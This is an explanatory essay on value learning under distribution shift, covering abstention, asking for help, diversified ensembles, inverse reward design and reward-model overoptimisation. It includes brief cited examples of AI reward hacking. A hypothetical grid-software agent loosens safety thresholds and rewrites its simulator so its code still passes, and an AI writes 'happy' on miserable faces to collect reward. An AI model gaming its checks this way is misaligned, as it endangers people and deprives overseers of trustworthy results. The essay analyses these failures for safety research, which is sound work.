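With high probability, the method gets at most about √(*d*/*n*) of the batch wrong and abstains on at most about the same share of ordinary cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here *n* is the number of training cases and also the number of test cases. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible the set of rules is. It is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible combination of verdicts. If *d* is 20 and *n* is a million, √(*d*/*n*) is about 0.45%. In ordinary learning, where test cases come from the same source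 as training cases, the corresponding figure is *d*/*n*, or 0.002%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a loss of about √(*d*/*n*) is unavoidable when test cases can be arbitrary.

The method must use the batch of unlabelled test examples to decide where to abstain. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that such examples are provably necessary. If the designer fixed in advance which inputs the model would answer, an adversary could find one error among them and fill the whole batch with copies. When the decision depends on the batch, the repetition is itself a reason for suspicion. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters by repeating the images that a classifier got wrong. A variant of their method kept accuracy high while rejecting mostly the repeated images. In a second test, they trained on lower-case letters and added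 capitals to the test batch, and the variant rejected mostly the capitals.

The guarantee limits only the share of errors in a batch, which is a problem for a value model. Suppose a planner submits a thousand plans, and only one involves bred servants. No second rule disagrees with the first on many of these plans, so the method may answer for all thousand. One error in a thousand can be well within the limit, but a search for the highest score may pick the plan that was misjudged.

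Applying the method only to plans that the planner has chosen helps. If the planner proposes each day to breed servants, a month's proposals will contain enough of these plans for the method to detect them. This protects well against errors that do harm through repetition, but it gives no protection against an error that can do its harm in a single occurrence.

If even the best available rule is wrong about 1% of cases, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below roughly 10%, the square root of 1%. The guarantee also requires the correct verdicts to stay the same between training and use, so it lapses if people change their minds. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where the training data leave out some groups of people, because it would then abstain mainly on cases involving those groups. A hospital system could harm one group of patients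 by repeatedly returning "don't know" for them, even if it made no errors.

Two recent papers study learners that receive cases one at a time, some ordinary and some planted by an adversary. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) penalises an abstention only if the case was ordinary. In one algorithm from *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), the learner knows how ordinary cases are distributed. It abstains when both possible verdicts would leave a rich set of hypotheses still possible, which seldom happens with an ordinary case. The designer can choose how many mistakes to accept in return for fewer abstentions. This is sensible for spam filtering, but in a value model the adversary's freedom to choose where the mistakes occur matters more than their number.

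### Questions about the wind

All these methods become safer as the set of hypotheses grows, but they also abstain more. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, illustrates the burden this could place on the people who have to answer the system's questions. In his example, the training data rate happy people highly and suffering people poorly. The simplest rule that fits might give high ratings to anything human-shaped that claims to be happy, including mechanical dolls. A system that looked for ambiguities could ask whether brains are necessary. But it might first spend weeks asking about irrelevant details such as wind patterns and elevation, and only ask about brains long after the programmers had lost interest.

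The numbers support his worry. If twenty features were always all present or all absent in training, people have judged only two combinations, leaving 1,048,574 unlabelled. If any rule might be correct, each answer settles only the combination it was about, so the programmers would need about two years to cover the rest at one question a minute, day and night.

The designer can shorten the list by assuming that only a few features matter. If the correct rule depends on at most two of the twenty, 400 rules fit the training data: one for each single feature, and two for each of the 190 pairs, one requiring both features and one requiring either. A KWIK learner would then abstain at most 399 times. If it could choose its own questions, and each one ruled out half of the remaining rules, nine questions would be enough. But if a third feature matters, the correct rule is not on the list and the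 guarantee no longer holds.

Even then, nothing leads the program to ask about brains before wind, because each feature appears in 39 of the 400 rules. People find it obvious that brains matter more, but that judgement isn't in the training data.

Active learning, in which a program chooses the most informative questions to ask, can make matters worse. A tank classifier that relied on brightness might show its users a series of grey rectangles and ask which are tanks. The users would say none, and the program would learn very precisely how bright a picture must be to count as a tank. In *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) mentions this tendency to ask weird questions and suggests drawing the questions from a realistic model of what people might ask. This would remove the grey rectangles, but it might also remove questions about mechanical dolls and bred servants, which are weird but need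 an answer.

I think a better way to reduce the number of questions is to ask only when the answer would affect a decision. All 400 rules approve of a plan with all twenty features, so a planner that sticks to volunteers never has to ask anything. It can ask about wind when it considers a plan without wind. The number of questions depends on how far the planner departs from familiar situations, and the people in charge can decide whether a plan is worth the questions it raises. The drawback is that the planner will give up some harmless plans because nobody has time to answer the questions about them.

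Soares looked for a way to use the system's model of people. If that model were good enough, the system might already have the data to work out that people care more about brains than about breezes. He thought it would be difficult to design the system to use this data in exactly the right way. Much also depends on how the system generates its hypotheses, because it can't ask about the interpretation that matters if that interpretation isn't on its list.

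### Asking before acting

KWIK was originally meant to make programs explore more, by treating "don't know" as a reason to investigate. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly crosses a network of paths without knowing what each step costs. An agent that guesses the costs from its first trip concludes that its route, at 13, has the lowest cost. It never tries another route that it estimates at 14 but that actually costs 12. An agent that knows which costs it can't yet work out treats them as zero for the time being, so it tries the other route and finds that it costs less.

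That is harmless when the penalty for a wrong turn is one extra unit, but a value model's unknown cases include plans that nobody can undo. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm, since most algorithms try everything and see what works. The paper defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and gives the agent a mentor to ask instead of experimenting.

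The agent in the paper asks a mentor for help when it needs to. As it learns, its performance approaches the mentor's and the share of occasions on which it asks falls towards zero. This holds even if the agent can't recover from its errors and never gets to start again. The mentor must be available and competent, though, because an agent that does as well as its mentor also shares the mentor's mistakes. Any result of this kind also depends on answers carrying over to similar situations, since otherwise the agent would have to ask every time. A designer has to specify what counts as similar, as with the methods that measure distance from the training data.

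Benjamin Plaut, one of the researchers behind this result, has made it part of a wider agenda on generalisation and caution. He argues that many AI failures happen because the world differs from the training data, and that no amount of training will cover every difference. An agent should therefore detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously, by asking for help or falling back on something safe. In related work, Plaut and Sarah Liaw obtained a similar guarantee, though under stronger assumptions, for an agent that has no mentor but can always choose a safe default, such as doing nothing.

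The detection half of the agenda has gone less well. Tu Trinh, Plaut and colleagues tested detection on two video games, including CoinRun, where the goal is to reach a coin. During training the coin is always next to the right-hand wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" are rival hypotheses that fit equally well. When the designers move the coin, an agent that has learned the second goal runs past it. The researchers gave the agent a mentor and compared ways of deciding when to ask for help. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were ineffective. The agent did better with a simple rule of asking for help after it had spent a while on a level without solving it.

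The failure makes sense given what such detectors measure. A level with the coin moved has the same walls, coin and background, and only their arrangement is new. Comparing the goals that fit the training data would reveal that they conflict here, but the agent had learned only one of them.

The simple rule works in the game because the game shows whether the agent has solved the level. An agent waiting at the wrong wall gets no further, and that delay can prompt it to ask for help. This doesn't carry over to values. A planner that has learned the wanting rule and breeds a million contented servants gets the result it was looking for, so there is no delay to prompt it to ask.

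## Finding the rival readings of a value

The four rules about wanting and freedom were easy to compare because we could write them all down. But ordinary training produces a single function, so a designer who wants the model to abstain when rival readings disagree must first find a way to produce those readings.

The rivals don't have to include a rule that is right about everything. With yes-or-no verdicts, a model that abstains whenever its candidates disagree gives a wrong verdict only if every candidate is wrong about that case. Suppose the correct rule is "both", but the model has only the wanting rule and the freedom rule. These disagree about the bred servant and about the worker who hates a job but may quit, so the model abstains on both cases. Needing one correct candidate for each case is a weaker requirement than realisability, but it is enough only while the model keeps all its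 candidates. If somebody labels the servant's situation bad and the model discards the wanting rule, only the freedom rule is left, and the model confidently approves of the worker's situation.

### When a concept gains a dimension

Kaj_Sotala's problem of added dimensions shows how rival readings arise. Sotala pictured a creature on a flat plane, where a rectangle marks an area it may not enter. The creature then discovers height. The rectangle's walls might go up forever, or they might stop at some height, above which the creature may cross. Everything it learned on the plane fits both answers. Landowners faced a similar question. Someone buying a field in 1850 had little reason to ask how far up their ownership reached, but after the invention of the aeroplane, courts and legislators eventually decided that it reaches only to a certain height.

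Children also learn to distinguish more dimensions as they grow. Below the age of about five, they tend to confuse the amount of liquid in a glass with its height. If all the glasses at home have the same width, a child's wish for more juice could mean a larger amount or a higher level. A parent could then satisfy the wish without adding any juice, by using a tall, thin glass. That meets the only criterion the child has, but the child will object to it a year or two later.

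In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explains that model splintering happens when the features or concepts that a goal is built on break down. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new situation. Sometimes there is only one sensible way to do this. A car in a new colour is still a car, and physicists kept a recognisable concept of energy after relativity. But the everyday idea of temperature can be extended in at least two ways, as a quantity in physics and as the feeling of a hot or cold day.

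Armstrong doesn't believe in a true essence of human value that would settle such choices. He is still fairly hopeful, because people have extended moral concepts before. For example, he sees a fairly direct path from the claim that all men are created equal to votes for women, although the men who wrote it didn't intend that.

A learner can't make such extensions without assumptions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) shows, for one class of models, that agreement on observed attributes carries over to unseen ones only if some assumed structure links the two. Producing several candidates lets the designer use several assumptions instead of relying on one.

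### Happy faces

In Armstrong's main example, every smiling face in the training images has the word "happy" written on it, and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". A classifier can get all the labels right from either the faces or the words. If an AI system is rewarded for images that the classifier labels happy, and later becomes able to change the text, it can collect the reward by writing "happy" on miserable faces. Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works, published a benchmark based on this problem. It tests whether, once faces and words no longer match, a program can produce more than one interpretation of the labels.

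This example has the same structure as the one about volunteers and prisoners, with "face" and "text" in place of "wanting" and "freedom". But Armstrong points out that even the number of features is a human judgement. He imagines a training set of images with one digit above another, always either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could also use the upper-left curve of either zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. If the program is then given many unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it should distinguish top from bottom, whereas images that combine the left half of a zero with the right half of a one should lead it to distinguish left from right. The unlabelled images therefore determine which candidates are worth having.

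A system that understands the world well might not need to search long for the intended reading. If the training data are videos of happy people, the reading "make more videos like these" will always fit best, and a system that acted on it could fill the universe with videos. But Armstrong expects "make actual people happy" to be a fairly simple reading too, far simpler than one about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved.

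### Training heads to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned the search for candidates into a training method, which they call DivDis. It uses a neural network with several heads, final layers that each give their own answer but share the rest of the network. Training minimises

misfit of every head on the labelled images + λ₁ × mutual information between heads on unlabelled images + λ₂ × a penalty on lopsided answers.

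The misfit term makes every head fit the labels. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. The last term stops a head from giving all the unlabelled images the same label.

It might seem simpler to reward the heads for giving different answers. But a head that always contradicts another relies on exactly the same feature, so Lee and colleagues make the answers independent instead. For happy faces, take an unlabelled pool with equal numbers of all four combinations of face and word:

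| Rules learned by two heads | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Text, and text again | 1.00 |
| Text, and the opposite of text | 1.00 |
| Text, and both | 0.31 |
| Both, and either | 0.12 |
| Text, and face | 0.00 |

Training therefore favours one head that responds to the text and one that responds to the face.

In the second stage, the program finds the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, people label a few of them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. One label is sometimes enough, but Lee and colleagues normally used sixteen. They also tried choosing a head without new labels, by displaying the part of an image that each head relied on. In one test, the images showed a digit beside a vehicle, and the vehicle was supposed to determine the label. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person could choose between them by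 seeing which part of a single training image each one used.

DivDis worked well on a dataset of bird images modified so that, during training, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, while a pair of independently trained networks reached 34.8%, or 36.0% when labels were used to choose the better of the two. Models trained in the usual way can all learn the same shortcut, which is a problem for designers who measure ignorance by training several models and comparing them. With four labels, DivDis also did better than two rival methods with 128.

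DivDis's other results varied. It detected tumours in images from an unfamiliar hospital with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative tested. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, its accuracy was only 55.0% for the group it classified least accurately. Other methods reached up to 81.1% on this measure when researchers tuned them with group labels, but at most 40.6% without those labels.

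### What makes the candidates good

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement directly. They assumed that somebody would always choose the best candidate, so any failure came from the candidates. Each method worked best with a particular mixture of unlabelled images, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points with other mixtures.

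For example, if the face and the word in the happy faces data conflict in every unlabelled image, the face rule always contradicts the text rule. D-BAT rewards this disagreement, but DivDis penalises it as heavily as two copies of the text rule, because either pair shares a full bit of mutual information. If the face and the word match in half of the images, the two rules are independent, which is what DivDis rewards. A designer can't tell which method to use without knowing how often the features conflict.

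The type of network mattered about as much as the images. Replacing the best type with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues changed only the unlabelled data, and D-BAT's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 55.4% with one type of network but rose from 56.7% to 77.0% with another.

Adding more candidates didn't compensate. On the bird images, using the second-best network, D-BAT scored 57.1% with either two or five candidates. Benoit and colleagues also proved that a set of candidates can be very diverse and still contain nothing better than a guess. For *n* unlabelled cases with yes-or-no labels, there can be 2*n* − 1 candidates such that any two agree on at most half the cases and none is right on more than half.

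The servant and the unhappy worker are an example with *n* = 2. If "both" is the correct rule, both situations are bad. The wanting rule gets only the worker right, the freedom rule gets only the servant right, and "either" gets neither right. Any two of these three rules agree on at most one case, so they pass the test for diversity. A designer who must choose one of them will misjudge at least one case, but can avoid both errors by keeping all three and abstaining when they disagree. For a value model, diversification therefore looks more useful for deciding when to abstain than for finding the correct rule, though most of these experiments measured the accuracy of the chosen rule.

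### Choosing between the wall and the coin

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues at Aligned AI tried a similar approach on the coin game, using the test with moved coins from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and saved images from the first 50 steps of each, but received no reward. A program called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the wall and one for reaching the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each. The researchers trained the agent further on the chosen reward and tested it on 50,000 levels.

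| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

An agent that only moves right often gets the coin by running into it. Ordinary training scored 3.6 points above that baseline, and ACE with one human choice scored 16.2 points above it. The researchers also saw the ACE agent turn back for a coin where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and success in one game is weak evidence for their suggestion that the algorithm could scale to a full solution. ACE was also proprietary, which made the result harder for outsiders to check. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues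 (2025) later wrote about using ACE when a misleading feature predicts the training labels perfectly.

A simpler remedy for the coin game is to vary the coin's position slightly in the labelled levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere, without needing a second candidate. A designer can add that variety only after realising that the coin's position matters. With ACE, the designer doesn't have to realise this, but still needs levels in which the coin has moved.

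### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) produces rival readings without a pool of unlabelled cases. In its example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favours dirt paths over lawns. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally has no reason to avoid it and may drive through it.

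Their method treats the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and only for the environment she had in mind. It assumes that she is likely to state a reward if it would produce good behaviour there:

P(stated reward given true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training),

where β is larger for a more competent designer. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, so Alice's reward reveals how she ranks those two. But she would have stated the same reward whether the true value of a lava square was −10 or +10, because neither value would have changed the robot's behaviour on a map without lava. The robot's uncertainty about lava therefore stays as wide as it was at the start.

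The robot must also plan cautiously. In a made-up example, suppose a short route is worth 5 plus the value of one lava square, a detour over dirt is worth 3, and the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava, because the short route is worth 5 on average. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the short route could be worth −5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned for the worst case at each step. Their results depended on what counted as zero reward, and were best when they set zero to the average on the training map. A later study, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the cautious robot as one that prefers actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

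The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. When the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, it avoided lava reliably. In a second version, which resembled the happy faces example, two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors agreed on.

In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava and received only 50 numbers for each square. The stated reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot still avoided lava when the researchers fitted this reward directly to the 50 numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. The same could happen to a value model that receives a report that a being consents,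 if the report omits how the being came to consent.

Inverse reward design also applies naturally to moral principles. People came to believe that we should respect each other's wishes in a world where nobody could breed beings to have particular wishes. They would probably have stated the same principle whether or not they thought engineered wishes deserved respect. The principle is therefore much better evidence of how they think we should treat volunteers and prisoners than of how they think we should treat servants bred to want to serve.

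The method has a serious drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold, so they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. The method also assumes that the stated reward works well in training, so it would have treated the Athenians' approval of the slave market as good evidence.

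### Supplying the edge cases

DivDis and ACE need unlabelled cases in which relevant features that usually occur together appear separately. Engineers can photograph ducks on land, but there are no records of bred servants. A designer can take descriptions from fiction and philosophy, or have a language model write thousands of stories that combine the features in unusual ways. The planner's proposals are probably a better source, since those are the cases the value model will have to judge. None of these sources helps with a mind-manipulation strategy that no one can describe.

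Even when the pool contains the right cases, they may be too rare to influence training. If all four combinations of wanting and freedom are equally common, having one head learn each rule lowers the mutual information by one bit, compared with two heads that both learn the wanting rule. If the pool is 99% volunteers and prisoners, in equal numbers, and 1% bred servants, the reduction is only 0.07 bits. Now suppose that it was calm in every labelled case but windy in half the unlabelled ones. A head could learn that a situation is good if the being wants it and there is no wind, which would lower the mutual information by about 0.69 bits, ten times as much. The program would then send people questions about wind, as Soares feared. A designer can give rare cases more weight, but only after deciding which ones matter. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*,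 Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) also criticise this kind of training for the computation it requires and its dependence on unfamiliar samples that someone must supply.

A program can look for some features by itself. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a method for splitting a concept that a network already recognises into narrower ones. The method looks for recurring patterns in the network's internal activity and treats each as a possible sub-concept, which people can interpret by looking at the training examples that activate it most strongly. It might split "wants the situation" into wanting it for the pay and wanting it for the company, but it is unlikely to find "wants it because somebody engineered the desire" if no example contains such a desire.

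Choosing between candidates is also harder for values than for birds. Anyone who knows birds can label a duck on land correctly, and the images in the coin game were just as easy to judge, so a few labels reliably identify the better head. But candidate readings of a value disagree on edge cases, where people's verdicts may be unstable or divided. A few unreliable labels could eliminate the better candidate, so it is safer to keep several and abstain when they disagree. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) found that, with subjective labels, whether to encourage or suppress differences between models depends on how the annotators disagree.

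Inverse reward design needs a record of the conditions under which people formed their judgements, though it doesn't need edge cases. In Alice's example that record is a map with two kinds of ground, but for moral judgements it would have to cover most of human life. A model that treated every departure from those conditions the way it treats lava in Alice's example would reject nearly everything.

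A designer could narrow down the differences by asking people which ones could matter, and the model could then use only those to produce rival readings. Someone who can't decide whether it is wrong to breed willing servants may still be sure that the origin of the servants' wishes is relevant, but not the wind. Designers would have to check whether changing the order and wording of the questions affects people's answers about relevance less than it affects their verdicts.

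## Low confidence under optimisation

The bird images used to test DivDis came from a dataset that nobody had searched for high-scoring images. But a planner picks the plans that a value model rates highest, which are a very unusual sample of plans.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

If forty plans are equally good, and the model's estimate for each is off by an independent random error that follows a bell curve, the highest estimate will be about two standard deviations too high. *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning*, a LessWrong post, uses this example to explain what physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. The overestimate comes entirely from picking the highest estimate, since each estimate is unbiased on its own. It grows slowly with the number of plans, to about 3.2 standard deviations for a thousand plans and 4.5 for 200,000.

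A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan favours plans the model is unsure about. Suppose there are 900 familiar plans and 100 unfamiliar ones, all with a true value of 0. The model's scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar plans and 3 for the unfamiliar ones. The top familiar plan will score about 3.2 and the top unfamiliar plan about 7.5, so the planner will almost certainly choose an unfamiliar plan, though only one in ten plans is.

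The post recommends subtracting two standard deviations from every estimate when comparing forty plans, and more for a larger set. If we subtract three here, the top familiar plan scores 0.2 and the top unfamiliar plan falls to −1.5. The post acknowledges that real errors may be correlated, and that very large errors are often more common than a bell curve implies. The correction also requires the model's reported standard deviations to match the size of its errors. If it reports a standard deviation of 1 for every plan, the top unfamiliar plan scores 4.5 and wins. Penalising doubt therefore removes plans with high reported uncertainty, but the search can still find plans that the model confidently overrates.

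Random error alone makes search disappointing but not harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero:

expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

If the two variances are equal, a plan's true value is on average half its score, so a plan that scores 4 is worth 2 and a plan that scores 8 is worth 4. A harder search therefore still finds better plans. For the true value to fall while the score rises, the errors must follow a different pattern, for example by growing as plans become more extreme.

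### What the score leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described one way this happens. When an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values. Armstrong quotes this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, and adds that if an AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two variables will make it care about happiness.

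Suppose a value model has learned the wanting rule and has no input for freedom. A planner has 100 units of money to spend on making beings content or on keeping them free to leave, through savings, transport and other jobs. Each unit spent on freedom is unavailable for contentment, so the highest-scoring plan spends nothing on freedom, even though the model doesn't rate freedom as bad. Dividing the money at random would have left the beings some freedom. The model stays confident because none of its inputs has become unusual.

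*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. The danger comes from competence in the sense that a clumsy agent could not have made these changes.

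Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much a designer would have to specify to avoid such results. In its simplest version, each outcome is safe or unsafe at random, and the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The designer must then supply at least

D / (chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome)

bits of information, where D measures how far the desired rate of safety exceeds the rate among outcomes in general. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the designer wants 90% safety, and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome. D is then 8.5 bits, and the total is 8.5 million bits. A yes-or-no judgement supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 8.5 million of them. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice, because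 a realistic outcome is a long and detailed history that the agent is very unlikely to be able to produce exactly.

The theorem assumes that judging one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which removes the main reason for having a value model. If one of the four rules about wanting and freedom is correct, two judgements are enough to identify it, and it then covers any number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues try to relax the assumption by grouping outcomes that share a value, but argue that the designer would still have to cover millions or billions of groups. This seems too pessimistic if a few dozen considerations account for most of what people value, but not if small details keep mattering. Marklund and colleagues also prove that optimising an imperfect objective gently enough can be better than planning with no information, even if optimising it fully would be catastrophic.

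### Averaging or the worst case

A designer who has several rival hypotheses can have the planner combine their scores. Suppose there are two plans and two hypotheses about human values:

| Hypothesis | Credence | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| Second | 0.1 | 10 | −200 |
| Average, weighted by credence | | 10 | 70 |
| Worst case | | 10 | −200 |

A planner that maximises the average picks B, which averages 70 to A's 10. A planner that maximises the worst case picks A, which looks like the cautious choice.

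Suppose a far-fetched third hypothesis scores A at −300 and B at −250, and these become the worst cases for the two plans. The worst-case planner then switches to B, which it had just rejected as too dangerous, even if the new hypothesis has a credence of only one in a trillion. The averages barely move even at a credence of one in a thousand, to 9.7 for A and 69.7 for B.

Armstrong defends averaging partly because a worst-case rule contains no information about trade-offs. So once things are going badly according to one hypothesis, the planner will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of improving them by that hypothesis's standard. If one hypothesis were that harvesting any stalk of wheat is murder, it would determine the worst case for nearly every plan, and the planner would let people go hungry to save a few stalks.

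He also argues that averaging over possible values can make an AI very cautious. In his model, some variables add value in proportion to their size. Others are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and losing one of them cancels the value of everything in the first group. Variables in a third group, which includes suffering, are disastrous when they fall below zero, with a penalty that grows exponentially. The AI knows the candidates for each group but not which of them belong there. If five of twenty candidates are truly necessary, destroying one of the twenty removes, on average, a quarter of the value in the first group. A disaster variable at −10 carries a penalty of e¹⁰, about 22,000, so even a 1% chance that it matters lowers the expected value by 220. Getting the number of truly necessary variables somewhat wrong does little damage, but leaving a variable out or putting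 it in the wrong group can be ruinous.

Armstrong says that a good reason to judge plans by their worst case can be used to improve the numbers in the average. For example, if plan B's −200 stands for an irreversible catastrophe, it is probably too mild. At −20,000, plan B averages 90 − 2,000 = −1,910, and the averaging planner also picks A.

A commenter under the post objected that this fails against an adversary. Suppose an enemy has placed landmines to hit your vehicle, and you can't predict where. You have to plan for the worst placement, because the enemy will have looked for it. A planner's search has a similar effect on a value model even without an enemy, since it looks for whichever plan the average overrates most.

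Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had already criticised Armstrong's approach in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Demski first argues that an average of several objectives that are not quite right is itself not quite right. It may withstand more optimisation than any one of them, but he sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited optimisation.

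He also doubts that a reasonable credence in the true hypothesis is enough. Suppose every hypothesis scores plans from 0 to 1, and the true one has a credence of 0.4. A plan that scores 0 on the true hypothesis and 1 on all the others averages 0.6, which beats the 0.4 average of a plan with the opposite scores. Only a credence above ½ rules this out.

Armstrong replied that the example assumes true value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If losing one key variable greatly reduces value under the true hypothesis, maximising the average will usually protect that variable. Demski added that hypotheses learned from the same data should overlap, so it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing one, but he didn't think this was quite enough. The rules about wanting and freedom support his doubt, because they give the same answer for every volunteer but different answers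 for every bred servant.

Demski and Armstrong differ less about realisability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is right. Demski points out that averaging generally has strong guarantees only under this assumption. Armstrong accepts this, and says the set of hypotheses must be so large that we can be confident it leaves nothing out. Calibration doesn't remove the need for the assumption. Demski says a model can learn to lower its high estimates if they have often been wrong, but it has had little chance to learn about the extreme values that a powerful search produces, because it has rarely encountered them.

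Armstrong's argument is strongest where a designer can say roughly how bad each loss would be. Nobody can say this about the bred servant, and if the designer underestimates the loss, a planner that maximises the average will exploit the error. Demski leans towards quantilisation instead, in which the planner picks at random from, say, the best tenth of ordinary plans. If one plan in a thousand involves bred servants and the model overrates it, a planner that picks at random from the top hundred will choose it one time in a hundred, while a maximising planner would choose it every time.

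### A sum of logarithms

Armstrong has also suggested a compromise between two readings of a goal, which is to maximise log R₁ + log R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are a plan's scores on the two readings. He applies it to the AI trained on videos of happy people, which could aim either for happy people or for more videos. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, and each unit can make either one person happy or ten videos:

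| What the planner maximises | Happy people | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 0 | 1,000 |
| Lower of the two scores | 91 | 91 |
| Sum of the logarithms | 50 | 500 |

The logarithm of a score falls steeply as the score approaches zero, so the planner doesn't sacrifice either reading completely. The result also doesn't depend on units. If the designer counted each video as two half-videos, R₂ would double for every plan, which would add the same constant to every sum of logarithms and leave the resources evenly split. If the credences are unequal, the designer can multiply each logarithm by the credence of its reading. In this example, a reading with a credence of 0.1 would then get a tenth of the resources.

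The sum depends on where the designer puts zero. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so we have to add a constant to every score before applying the sum to plans A and B. If we add 201, plan A wins by 5.35 to 5.14, but if we add 300, plan B wins by 5.85 to 5.74. The compromise therefore works best where zero has a natural meaning, such as no happy people.

It also suits goods that a planner can divide. If one reading forbids breeding willing servants, breeding half as many would not be a compromise. The designer could make that reading score any plan with bred servants at zero, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the reading would veto every such plan however small its credence. A far-fetched reading could veto plans in the same way.

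### Ensembles of reward models

In practice, designers don't usually have a list of hypotheses with credences. They train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat this ensemble as a sample of what the data allow. The planner can then maximise the lowest score that any member gives, or

average of the members' scores − λ × variance of the members' scores,

where the variance measures their disagreement and λ sets the size of the penalty.

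The penalty works only as far as the members make different mistakes. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 100, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. Each error then has a part that all the members share, with a variance of 80, and a part specific to that member, with a variance of 20. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so the members' disagreement reflects, on average, only the other 20% of the error variance. Averaging five members' scores also reduces the variance only from 100 to 84. As the penalty removes plans on which the members disagree, the search increasingly selects plans on which they share a large error.

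Researchers have measured this kind of failure by letting a large reward model stand in for people. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, used it to label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models. One method was best-of-*n*, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The true score first rose and then fell, and the gain closely followed the formula

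*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised responses have moved from the original ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. On this formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to nothing at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues had fitted the formula to searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for searches of up to 60,000.

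Larger reward models and more data both helped. For reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot itself to get high scores, log *d* replaces the second *d* in the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this second formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

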